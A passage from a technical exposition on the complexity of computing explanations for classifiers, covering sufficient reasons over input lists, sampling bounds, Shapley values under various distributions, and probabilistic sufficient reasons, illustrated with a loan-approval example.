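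A greedy algorithm finds a fairly small reason quickly. At each step, it adds the feature that distinguishes x from the most remaining inputs with the other decision. Suppose there are m such inputs at the start and the smallest reason has k features. Those k features together distinguish x from all the remaining inputs, so at least one of them distinguishes x from at least 1/k of those inputs, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After t steps, at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ inputs remain. This is less than 1 once t reaches k ln m, so the greedy reason has at most about k ln m features. If k is 3 and m is 1,000, that is about 21 features. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better factor than ln m unless P = NP.

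The greedy algorithm can select more features than necessary, even on a short list. Suppose feature a distinguishes x from the first three of six refused applicants, b from the last three, and c from the first, second, fourth and fifth. The algorithm selects c first and then has to add both a and b, although a and b alone are enough. Running the deletion algorithm on the result, starting with c, removes the unnecessary feature here.

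### The coverage filter on a list

Testing whether a sufficient reason E passes the coverage filter also becomes tractable over a list, although it is Π₂ᵖ-complete in general. Cooper and Amgoud need to check only one candidate rival for each listed input y that E doesn't cover. A rival that covers y and every listed input E covers can use only the features of x whose values all those inputs share. The set of all such features is the largest possible rival, and it is sufficient if any smaller rival is. The test therefore needs at most N checks, or about N² × n steps in total, and finding a reason that passes takes about N² × n² steps. Among the lender's five applicants, {4} and {1, 2} both cover A and B, while {1, 3} covers only A and so fails the filter.

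### A published hardness result that seems to disagree

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, state that finding an irreducible sufficient reason for one decision of a neural network over a dataset is intractable unless P = NP. They say that even approximating the smallest sufficient reason is intractable, including when the dataset contains a single input. But their own definition considers only the inputs in the dataset that match x on S. Under that definition, when the reason must hold without exception, the deletion algorithm above finds an irreducible reason and the greedy algorithm approximates the smallest one, both in polynomial time.

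The proof covers exactly that case, but it uses a different kind of completion. It keeps x's values on S and copies the remaining values from the listed input, so the resulting hybrid need not be in the list. Let x be all 1s and the only listed input be all 0s. Choosing different sets S then produces every possible assignment. Given a formula φ that is false when all its variables are true, the network accepts an input if φ is true or every feature is 1. The set of all features is then irreducible exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

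So the result holds for explanations that test hybrids, but not for explanations over the listed inputs. The deletion algorithm also fails with hybrids, because fixing another feature of x changes which input we test and can make a sufficient set insufficient.

### Reasons for the whole model over a list

A set of features S is a whole-model reason over a list of inputs if the model gives the same decision to every pair of listed inputs that agree on S. It is irreducible if no feature can be removed from S without breaking this property. Bassan and colleagues show that finding an irreducible reason takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, because we can compare all pairs of listed inputs. A list of 10,000 applicants has about 50 million pairs.

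When the inputs are restricted to a list, the irreducible whole-model reason is no longer guaranteed to be unique. If x₁ and x₂ agree for every listed applicant, a model that uses only x₁ has both {1} and {2} as irreducible reasons. Finding the smallest reason therefore requires a search again. This problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, although it is in P for them over all inputs. The list built from a hitting-set problem also proves this, because x is the only accepted input on it, so every pair of inputs with different decisions includes x.

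### Inputs within a few changes of x

An applicant may only care about people who differ from her in a few respects. If the context contains every input within r changes of x, its size is

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, r),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of n. With 60 features, this is 1,831 inputs for r = 2, about 36,000 for r = 3, 6 million for r = 5 and 93 billion for r = 10. For any fixed r, the size is polynomial in n, so we can write out the list and use the methods above. If some of these neighbours are impossible applicants, we can run a detector on each and discard those it rejects. Even an MLP detector causes no difficulty here, because we only have to evaluate it.

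The exponent grows with r, and for MLPs this is probably unavoidable. For any graph, a small MLP with one input feature per vertex can accept an input exactly when at least r features are 1 and their vertices are all connected to each other. Changing at most r features of the all-zero input can then reverse the decision exactly when the graph has a clique of r vertices. An algorithm whose exponent didn't depend on r would therefore make the clique problem fixed-parameter tractable.

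Perceptrons avoid this difficulty. When the features in S are fixed, the r most damaging changes are to the r most important features outside S. The best k features to fix are therefore the k most important, so sorting the features by importance finds a smallest sufficient reason for any r.

For other models, the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason depends on r:

- If r = 1, every set D(y) contains a single feature. The only irreducible reason consists of all the features that reverse the decision when flipped alone.
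- If r = 2, the sets can have two features, like the edges of a graph, and the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees. The reduction is from vertex cover. The tree tests the features in order until it finds a 1, then tests that vertex's later neighbours and accepts if any of them is 1. For the all-zero input, the sufficient reasons are exactly the vertex covers.

Small sets also make approximation easier. We can repeatedly look for a D(y) that shares no feature with our current set and add all its features, until no such D(y) remains. The sets we add don't overlap, and any sufficient reason needs at least one feature from each, so the result is at most r times as large as the smallest reason. To search exactly for a reason with at most k features, we can instead try adding each feature of the missed D(y) in turn, which takes at most rᵏ branches (243 for r = 3 and k = 5).

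### Why the lower bounds still hold

Amir and colleagues show that a context can't make a classifier easier to explain, but their result applies only when the class of detectors includes one that accepts every input. A list that accepts every input has 2ⁿ rows, so writing it down takes exponential time. The same is true of a neighbourhood with r = n. Their other lower bound, which compares a restricted query with explaining the detector, gives only the NP-hardness we found directly.

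The inputs have to be listed explicitly, because a context with very few inputs can still be hard to search if we only have a detector for it. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that, unless NP = RP, finding a satisfying assignment remains hard even when a formula has at most one. An MLP detector could accept only x and that assignment, so even a context with at most two inputs can be intractable to search.

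### Reasons that fail outside the list

If the list is only a sample of the inputs that can occur, a reason may hold for everyone on the list but fail for a new applicant. In the example, savings alone guaranteed approval on the list. However, someone with savings and a guarantor but no income or clean record, (0, 0, 1, 1), would be refused. The other two reasons, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, hold for all possible applicants, but scanning the list doesn't distinguish them from {4}.

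Reasons for different decisions can also conflict. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a model that classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as not a mammal because it lays eggs. If the sample has no platypus, which does both, each reason looks sufficient.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method can rule out such conflicts if it always returns at least one explanation and every explanation is irreducible. For example, suppose the four listed inputs are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which the model rejects, and (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which it accepts. The only irreducible reason for rejecting (0, 0, 0) is that its first feature is 0, because (1, 0, 0) is accepted and differs from it only in that feature. The only irreducible reason for accepting (1, 1, 1) is that its second feature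 is 1, because (1, 0, 1) is rejected and differs from it only in that feature. The unlisted input (0, 1, 0) matches both reasons, so one of them is wrong whichever way the model classifies it.

A method can avoid conflicts by giving up one of the other two properties. For example, it could report all n features every time, but such an explanation is rarely useful.

### How large a sample has to be

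Suppose the listed applicants are independent random draws from the population the lender will meet, and we choose a set S before looking at them. Let p be the probability that a random applicant matches x on S but gets the other decision. The chance that no such applicant appears among N draws is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN).

If the list contains no counterexample, we can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most ln(1/δ)/N. For 10,000 applicants and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.03%.

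The applicant who receives the explanation probably cares instead about the share of people *like her* for whom the reason fails. Only the M listed applicants who match her on S provide evidence about that share, so the bound becomes ln(1/δ)/M. If 50 of the 10,000 match, the failure rate could be as high as 6%. A sufficient reason over a context must have no counterexamples in that context, and neither bound can establish this.

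Both bounds assume that we chose S without using the list. An algorithm that searches the list for a reason picks a set because the list contains no counterexample to it, and if there are many candidate sets, some will have no counterexample just by chance. Suppose the list has five refused applicants, each described by 60 features that are fair coin flips unrelated to the decision. Each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of distinguishing x from all five, so we should expect about two features to look like sufficient reasons by themselves.

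To cover every possible choice, we can divide the permitted error δ equally among all 2ⁿ sets. The first bound then becomes

p ≤ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N.

For 60 features, 10,000 applicants and 95% confidence, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.45%. If we decide in advance to consider only reasons with at most three features, there are about 36,000 candidates and the bound is 0.13%. The bound for people like the applicant increases more. With 50 matching applicants and all 2⁶⁰ sets allowed, it is 89%, which is almost no guarantee. A simple remedy is to choose the reason using one part of the list and test it on the rest, since the original bounds then apply to the second part.

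A similar problem arises in databases, where a *quasi-identifier* is a set of columns that tells almost all rows apart. *Towards Better Bounds for Finding Quasi-Identifiers* (2022) finds a small one by running the greedy algorithm on a random sample of rows. To guarantee that the chosen columns separate all but a fraction ε of the pairs of rows, the method needs a number of rows proportional to m/√ε, where m is the number of columns. The sample size depends on m because the sample must expose every inadequate set of columns at once. An earlier method sampled pairs directly and needed a number of pairs proportional to m/ε. Sampling rows requires a smaller sample because R rows provide about R²/2 pairs.

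## Shapley values under different input distributions

A context counts all the inputs it allows equally, whereas a probability distribution weights each input by its probability. Shapley values are the best-known explanations that use such weights, and they give every feature a number instead of selecting a set of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP framework popularized them in machine learning by treating the features as players and the model's output as the winnings.

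### Definition and example

Let X be a random input drawn from the distribution. The *value function* v(S) is the model's average output over inputs that agree with x on the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S].

If all inputs are equally likely, v(S) is the completion count of S divided by the number of completions. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

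Suppose we reveal the features of x one at a time in a random order. The bracket is the change in the expected output when we reveal feature i after the features in S. The factor in front of it is the probability that exactly those features come before i. So φᵢ is the average change from revealing feature i. The n values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], because the expected output starts at E[f(X)] and ends at f(x) in every order.

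For the lender's rule f(x) = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) and the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the value function depends on the distribution as follows.

| Revealed features S | v(S), all 8 inputs equally likely | v(S), the 4 inputs with x₁ = x₂ equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 3/4 | 1 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1 |
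| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

With three features, the factors are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two. If all inputs are equally likely, the value for income is

φ₁ = 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/24.

The clean record and the guarantor get 1/12 each. The total is 5/8, which is 1 − 3/8.

If only the inputs with x₁ = x₂ can occur, the values are 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Revealing either of the first two features raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and nothing changes it afterwards. Each of the two is revealed before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half of the increase. The guarantor's value is 0 because it never affects the decision on these inputs.

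### Independent features

The formula sums over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets, so we can't use it directly when there are many features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, determine when Shapley values can be computed efficiently under a product distribution, in which the features are independent. They prove that computing a model's Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing its expected output.

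One direction is immediate. Since the Shapley values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], anyone who has them can work out the expected output.

For the other direction, let Vₖ be the sum of v(S) over all sets of k features, and let pᵢ be the probability that feature i has the same value as in x. We choose a number z > 0 and generate a random input. Each feature independently copies its value from x with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise we draw it from its own distribution. The probability of copying exactly the features in S is z^|S| / (1 + z)ⁿ, and the expected output is then v(S). But the procedure as a whole just samples from another product distribution, in which feature i matches x with probability (pᵢ + z)/(1 + z). If E_z[f] is the expected output under that distribution, then

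V₀ + zV₁ + z²V₂ + … + zⁿVₙ = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z[f].

Computing the right-hand side for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which have a unique solution for V₀, …, Vₙ.

To get φᵢ, we do this for two smaller models, one with feature i fixed at its value in x and one with it fixed at the other value. The difference between their sums, weighted by set size and multiplied by 1 − pᵢ, is φᵢ. For the lender's income, the first model is x₂ ∨ x₃ and the second always refuses. The sums for x₂ ∨ x₃ are V₀ = 3/4, V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 1, so

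φ₁ = 1/2 × (1/3 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 1) = 11/24,

as before.

The expected output of a decision tree is easy to compute, because each leaf contributes its output times the probability of reaching it. Computing Shapley values is therefore in P for decision trees, and it is also in P for FBDDs and linear regression. The same holds for ensembles that sum their trees' outputs, because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values.

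Adding a threshold or another nonlinear step removes this advantage, as it did for additive models. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for tree ensembles that vote and list it as #P-complete for a single perceptron.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression outputs the probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its expected output is #P-hard even when all inputs are equally likely. This result is perhaps more surprising, since logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use.

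The reduction is from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers k₁, …, kₙ add up to 2c. Feature i gets the weight m·kᵢ, and the bias is −m(c + 1/2), where m is somewhat larger than n. The output is very close to 1 if the selected numbers total more than c, and very close to 0 otherwise.

We pair each selection with the selection of all the remaining numbers. In each pair, exactly one selection has a sum greater than c, unless both sums equal c. If H selections sum to exactly c, the expected output is therefore about (1 − H/2ⁿ)/2, and we can calculate H from the expected output. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with c = 3, three of the eight selections sum to more than 3, so the expected output is about 3/8 and H = 2. The two selections that sum to 3 are {3} and {1, 2}.

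As with counting for perceptrons, this hardness depends on large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, the knapsack table gives the probability of every possible total, and we just apply σ to each total. A developer can also explain the log-odds, t, instead of the probability. Because t is additive, its Shapley values are easy to compute. But they measure each feature's effect on the log-odds, which differs from its effect on the probability.

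### Circuits and approximation

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give a more direct algorithm for product distributions. It works for a class of logical circuits that includes FBDDs and can be exponentially smaller than them. The circuits must have two properties:

- They are *deterministic*, meaning that no input makes two branches of the same OR gate true.
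- They are *decomposable*, meaning that the branches of an AND gate have no features in common.

The lender's rule has such a circuit, x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃)).

The algorithm first pads the circuit so that both branches of each OR gate contain the same features. It then computes the sums V₀, V₁, … for every gate, working up from the features. At an OR gate, it adds the sums of the branches, since they are never true together. At an AND gate, the branches are independent, so it multiplies their sums for every way of dividing k fixed features between them and adds the products. In the lender's circuit, the branch x₂ has the sums 1/2, 3/2 and 1 (after padding with x₃), and the branch ¬x₂ ∧ x₃ has 1/4, 1/2 and 0. Adding them gives 3/4, 2 and 1, the values we used for the income.

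The problem is #P-hard if either property is missing. For example, a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of terms, is decomposable but usually not deterministic, because an input can make several terms true.

An efficient randomized algorithm can estimate the number of satisfying assignments of a DNF formula to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no such algorithm exists for the Shapley values of DNF formulas. Suppose we add a new feature y to a DNF formula φ and explain y = 1 in the model φ ∨ y. Revealing y raises the expected output in proportion to the probability that φ is false, so the Shapley value of y is zero exactly when φ is valid. An estimate within 50% would distinguish zero from any other value and therefore decide whether φ is valid, which is a coNP-complete problem.

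Arenas and colleagues extend the result to negation-free formulas with at most two variables per term, where validity is trivial to decide. They also prove, again under standard assumptions, that no efficient randomized algorithm for negation-free formulas can reliably decide which of two features has the smaller Shapley value.

These results don't rule out estimates with a small *absolute* error. Under a product distribution, we can draw a random input and a random order of the features, set the features before i to their values in x, and measure how much the output changes when we then do the same for feature i. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average of about 74,000 such changes is within 0.01 of φᵢ with 95% confidence, whatever the model and the number of features. This is accurate enough to show that a feature matters a lot, but not to distinguish a value of 0.001 from 0 or rank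 features with nearly equal values.

### Naive Bayes distributions

Features in real data are rarely independent. One of the simplest distributions with dependent features is naive Bayes, in which one feature, x₀, influences all the others, which are independent of each other once we know x₀. For example, x₀ could record whether an applicant repaid an earlier loan. Applicants who did are more likely to have a steady income and a clean record.

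Van den Broeck and colleagues show that under such distributions Shapley values can be hard to compute for a model that just outputs x₀. Suppose every feature of x is 1. If S contains feature 0, then v(S) = 1. Otherwise, v(S) is the probability that x₀ = 1 given that the features in S are 1. By Bayes' rule, this probability is

v(S) = σ(λ₀ + the sum of λᵢ over the features in S),

where λ₀ is the log-odds of x₀ = 1 before we know anything else, and λᵢ is the evidence from feature i, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely xᵢ = 1 is when x₀ = 1 than when x₀ = 0. So although the model reads only one feature, v(S) behaves like a logistic regression on all the others.

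We can now reuse the numbers k₁, …, kₙ, with λᵢ = m·kᵢ and λ₀ = −m(c + 1/2). The Shapley value of x₀ is 1 minus a weighted average of v(S) over the sets S without feature 0. Sets of k features and of n − k features get equal weight, so the pairing argument still works. The value is about 1/2 if no selection totals exactly c, and larger if one does. It is about 7/12 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and about 1/2 for 1, 2 and 5, which can't be split equally. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. (Some later papers report this result as #P-hardness, which is stronger than what the theorem states.)

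The published reduction has a gap, however, because it does not run in polynomial time when probabilities are written as fractions. Making λᵢ equal to m·kᵢ requires a probability as small as e^(−m·kᵢ), which takes about m·kᵢ bits to write as a fraction. The splitting problem is hard only if the numbers kᵢ are exponentially large, since otherwise the knapsack table solves it in polynomial time. The fractions are then exponentially long. The reduction does work if the distribution stores the logarithms of its probabilities, as software often does.

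For probabilities written as fractions, the Shapley value of x₀ is easy to approximate. The evidence λᵢ can't be much larger than the number of bits in the fractions, so we can round each λᵢ and use a knapsack table to count the sets with each size and rounded total. This gives any absolute error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. Replacing σ with a suitable polynomial is much faster, giving b correct digits in time polynomial in b. Unless P = NP, then, no reduction for fractions can separate the two cases by a gap visible in the first O(n) digits, as the published reduction does.

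### A list of inputs

The *empirical distribution* gives equal probability to each of N listed inputs. Smallest changes, checks and completion counts over this list can all be computed in polynomial time, and any single v(S) can be computed in one scan. But Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is still #P-hard, again even for a model that outputs a single feature.

Suppose x is the only listed input with x₀ = 1, and the model outputs x₀. For a set S without feature 0, let g(S) be the number of listed inputs that match x on S. The model outputs 1 only on x, so v(S) = 1/g(S). Adding feature 0 to S leaves x as the only match, so v(S ∪ {0}) = 1. The Shapley value of x₀ is therefore 1 minus a weighted average of 1/g(S) over all 2ⁿ such sets S.

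Adding inputs that match x on every feature except x₀ increases each g(S) by the same amount and changes the average. Adding features also changes the weights of sets of different sizes. The Shapley values for enough of these modified lists give a system of linear equations, and solving it gives the number of sets S with each value of g(S).

Those numbers are hard to compute. Draw a graph with one vertex per listed input and one per feature, and join an input to a feature wherever the input differs from x on that feature. A set S of features and a group of inputs that all match x on S have no edges between them, so together they form an *independent set* of the graph. Adding up 2^g(S) over all S therefore counts the graph's independent sets. Scott Provan and Michael Ball proved in 1983 that counting independent sets is #P-hard, even in graphs like this one, where every edge joins two different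 kinds of vertices.

This proof uses only simple fractions, so it also gives a sound hardness result for distributions that resemble naive Bayes. A list of N inputs is the same as a naive Bayes distribution whose hidden class has N possible values, one for each input. Sampling random orders still works because two scans give the exact change in v for each order.

### Markovian distributions

Dependence between features doesn't always make Shapley values hard to compute. In a Markovian distribution, the features form a sequence, and each depends on the earlier ones only through the feature just before it. An applicant's monthly payment record might be roughly like this. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proves that, under such distributions, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and for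 weighted automata, which process a sequence by multiplying one matrix per symbol.

The difficult step in computing the conditional expectation is dividing by the probability that a random input matches x on S, which is different for every S. If we fix features 3 and 7 and none in between, features 4, 5 and 6 depend only on those two. The probability of matching x on S is therefore a product with one factor for each pair of neighbouring fixed features, and we can divide by one factor at a time. An algorithm can go through the sequence once for each leaf of the tree, keeping track of the last fixed feature and how many it has fixed so far. Under naive Bayes, by contrast, the evidence from all the fixed features combines into one total, and there may be exponentially many possible totals.

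The result requires every transition to have positive probability, so it excludes contexts such as x₁ = x₂ but allows x₂ to equal x₁ with probability 0.999. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that their method extends to features that each depend on the few features just before them. The method is less useful for features such as income and guarantors, which have no natural order.

### Interventional and baseline values

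Many practical methods avoid conditioning altogether. The *interventional* variant, also called marginal, draws a whole input X from the distribution and then overwrites the features in S with their values from x:

v(S) = E[f(x on S, X on the other features)].

The *baseline* variant replaces X with one fixed reference input. The formula for φᵢ stays the same. If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional variants are identical, because knowing the values of the features in S does not change the distribution of the others.

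When the features are dependent, the interventional variant can be much easier to compute, because it involves no division and uses the same distribution for every S. The Shapley values for a mixture of distributions are therefore the weighted averages of those for its parts. A naive Bayes distribution is a mixture of two product distributions, one for each value of x₀. An empirical distribution is a mixture of N distributions that each contain a single input, so its interventional values are the averages of N baseline values. Each part is a product distribution, so the algorithm for independent features works on it. In both cases, the interventional values of trees and FBDDs can be computed in polynomial time, although the conditional values are hard to compute.

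The lender's list of five applicants, A to E, shows how much the two variants can differ. It includes savings, which the model ignores. The Shapley values for A's approval are:

| Feature | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.192 | 0.4 |
| Record | 0.108 | 0.1 |
| Guarantor | −0.003 | 0.1 |
| Savings | 0.303 | 0 |

The conditional variant assigns the largest value to savings because everyone on this list who has savings was approved. The interventional variant always assigns 0 to a feature that the model doesn't use.

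An auditor who wants to know which features the model uses would therefore prefer the interventional variant, but it evaluates the model on feature combinations that may never occur. In the context x₁ = x₂, it gives the lender's rule the values 5/12, 1/24 and 1/24, and gives "approve if x₁" the values 1/2, 0 and 0. The two models make the same decision on every possible applicant, so the difference comes entirely from impossible ones. Conditional values avoid this out-of-distribution problem because they depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur. For the same reason, they can't show which of two correlated features the model uses.

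Baseline values need no distribution, but they depend heavily on the reference input. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the reference (0, 0, 0) gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the reference also has a guarantor, (0, 0, 1), income gets 1 and the other two features get 0.

The easier variants, interventional and baseline values, are still hard to compute for expressive models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that both, like conditional values, are intractable for several kinds of neural network and for tree-ensemble classifiers such as random forests. The hybrids of an all-zero reference and an all-one input cover all 2ⁿ possible inputs. So if a network computes φ ∧ y for a formula φ and a new feature y, the baseline value of y is positive exactly when φ is satisfiable. For perceptrons, baseline values are the same as the Shapley values of a weighted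 vote. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing these is #P-complete.

### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for trees, shows how easily people can confuse the variants. Its developers claimed that it computes exact conditional values in polynomial time. The preprint of *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2020) gives, in an appendix, a counterexample with six records: two of (0, 0), one of (0, 1), one of (1, 0) and two of (1, 1). The tree tests x₁ and then x₂.

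Suppose we know only that x₂ = 0. Two of the three matching records have x₁ = 0, so the conditional expectation is 2/3 × f(0, 0) + 1/3 × f(1, 0). At the root, TreeSHAP weights each branch by its share of all six records, which is 1/2, so the weights don't account for the information x₂ gives about x₁.

Marzouk and de la Higuera describe TreeSHAP as an implementation of the interventional variant. That description fits this case, but not the case where we know only that x₁ = 0. There, the algorithm follows the left branch and uses its record counts, which gives the conditional expectation, 2/3 × f(0, 0) + 1/3 × f(0, 1). The interventional weights would be 1/2 and 1/2. The original algorithm therefore computes neither variant consistently, and its result can depend on the order in which the tree tests the features. The SHAP software also offers a separate tree algorithm that computes interventional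 values.

### Tensor trains and narrow networks

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend the tractable cases for the interventional variant. A *tensor train* stores one matrix for each value of each feature. To evaluate an input, we multiply the matrices that its feature values select, in order:

f(x) = A₁(x₁) A₂(x₂) … Aₙ(xₙ),

where the first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the result is a number. A tensor train can also represent a distribution. Markovian distributions need only small matrices, and a list of N inputs needs matrices of size N × N.

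If both the model and the distribution are tensor trains, computing interventional Shapley values is in P, and even in NC. NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size. The computation can run in parallel because we can multiply a long sequence of matrices in pairs, so a product of 1,000 matrices takes 10 rounds instead of 999 consecutive steps. Marzouk and colleagues translate decision trees, additive tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks into tensor trains, so the result covers these too.

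They also study binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Computing Shapley values is hard for these networks even if the number of layers is constant, but it takes polynomial time if the number of units per layer, w, is constant. Each unit in the first layer counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights and compares the count with a threshold. We can therefore read the features one at a time and keep w running counts, which have at most (n + 1)ʷ combinations for n features. With 100 features, this is about a million for three units but more than 10⁴⁰ for 20. The later layers depend only on the outputs of the first, so extra layers add little computation.

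If no threshold is larger than R, we can stop each count at R, which leaves at most (R + 1)ʷ combinations. For three units and R = 5, there are at most 216 combinations, regardless of the number of features. The exponent of n no longer depends on w, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

### Results by distribution, model and variant

In the table, "one feature" means a model that outputs the value of a single feature. The hardness results for perceptrons and logistic regression require large weights, except for conditional values over a list, which are #P-hard to compute even for one feature.

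| Distribution | Model | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Linear regression, decision trees, FBDDs, additive tree ensembles | P | P (same values) |
| Independent features | Logistic regression, perceptrons, voting ensembles, MLPs | #P-hard | #P-hard (same values) |
| Naive Bayes | One feature, decision trees | NP-hard if probabilities are stored as logarithms; unproved for fractions | P |
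| Markovian | Decision trees | P | P |
| List of N inputs | One feature, decision trees, FBDDs | #P-hard | P |
| List of N inputs | Perceptrons, MLPs | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| One reference input (baseline variant) | Decision trees, FBDDs | – | P |
| One reference input (baseline variant) | Perceptrons, MLPs | – | #P-hard |

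## Sufficient reasons that need hold only with high probability

Shapley values use an input distribution to give every feature a number. We can also use a distribution to relax sufficient reasons, which otherwise fail as soon as a single completion gets a different decision. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set of features S is a *δ-sufficient reason* for f(x) if

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ,

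where z is a random input. If all inputs are equally likely, this probability is the share of completions that get the same decision as x. For the lender's approved applicant (1, 1, 1), income alone is a 3/4-sufficient reason, while the smallest strict reasons have two features.

The difference in size can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a perceptron with 1,000 features, the first with weight 1,000 and the rest with weight 1, that accepts when the total is at least 1,250. For the all-ones input, a smallest strict reason contains the first feature and 250 others. But if all inputs are equally likely, fixing the first feature alone leads to acceptance with probability above 0.999999, because the other 999 features add about 500 on average and almost never less than 250.

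Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, give a practical argument for the relaxation. Manipulating a small region of an image can often change a classifier's decision, so a strict reason has to cover much of the image, even if the object in it is small.

A strict reason over all inputs holds under every distribution, but whether a δ-sufficient reason holds depends on the distribution we choose. Fixing income gives approval with probability 3/4 if all eight applicants are equally likely. If guarantors only sign for people with a clean record, and the six remaining applicants are equally likely, the probability is 2/3. In the context x₁ = x₂, the probability is 1. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) therefore uses probabilistic circuits to learn the distribution from data, since marginal probabilities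 can be computed exactly in these circuits.

### Adding a feature can lower the probability

A δ-sufficient reason can stop being δ-sufficient when more features are fixed, whereas a strict reason always stays sufficient. Take the refused applicant (1, 0, 0), who has a steady income but no clean record or guarantor, and suppose all inputs are equally likely.

| Features fixed | Probability of refusal |
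|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| {1} | 1/4 |
| {2} | 3/4 |
| {3} | 3/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

Her income counts in her favour, so fixing it makes a refusal less likely.

The deletion algorithm can therefore return a set that is not minimal. With δ = 5/8, suppose we try to remove features 2, 3 and 1 in that order. We have to keep feature 2, because {1, 3} gives a probability of only 1/2, and we keep feature 3 for the same reason. We then drop feature 1 and stop at {2, 3}, although {2}, {3} and even the empty set also meet the threshold.

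Here we could fix the problem by going through the features repeatedly until we can't drop any more, but this doesn't work for some other models. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with three features, where the model in effect accepts unless exactly two features are 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). The model accepts five of the eight possible inputs, so the empty set is a 5/8-sufficient reason. Fixing any one or two features at 1 lowers the probability to 1/2. The deletion algorithm therefore can't drop any single feature from the full set, so it returns all three.

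We defined an irreducible strict reason as one from which we can't drop any single feature. That condition is too weak for δ-sufficient reasons, so for them we require that no proper subset is δ-sufficient. In the example, the set of all three features meets the first condition but not the second.

### Neural networks: guess a set, then count

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for Boolean circuits and uniformly random inputs, deciding whether there is a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. MLPs can represent any circuit, so the result also applies to them.

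The NP part corresponds to guessing S, and the PP part to checking whether at least a fraction δ of the completions get the same decision. A single completion that changes the decision refutes a guess for a strict reason, but a δ-sufficient reason may have many such completions, so we have to know how many there are. The relaxed definition allows shorter reasons, but they are apparently harder to find, because the problem for strict reasons is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy by Toda's theorem.

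The hardness proof starts from E-MAJSAT, which asks whether we can set k given variables of a formula φ so that most assignments to the rest satisfy it. Wäldchen and colleagues point out three differences from our problem. We can't choose the values of the features we fix, we may fix any features we like, and the threshold is δ instead of one half. They remove these differences in a chain of reductions. For δ = 1/2 and k ≥ 3, a single construction is enough:

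1. Let a *coin* be the parity of k + 1 new features. As in the proof for two FBDDs, a reason with at most k features can't fix this parity, so the coin is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. We replace each variable that E-MAJSAT leaves random with a coin.
2. Each of the k variables that we may set gets two features, both 1 in x. The values (1, 0) mean true and (0, 1) mean false.
3. The network rejects if any pair is (0, 0). Otherwise, if some pair is (1, 1), it accepts when one extra coin is 1. If every pair has exactly one 1, it evaluates φ.

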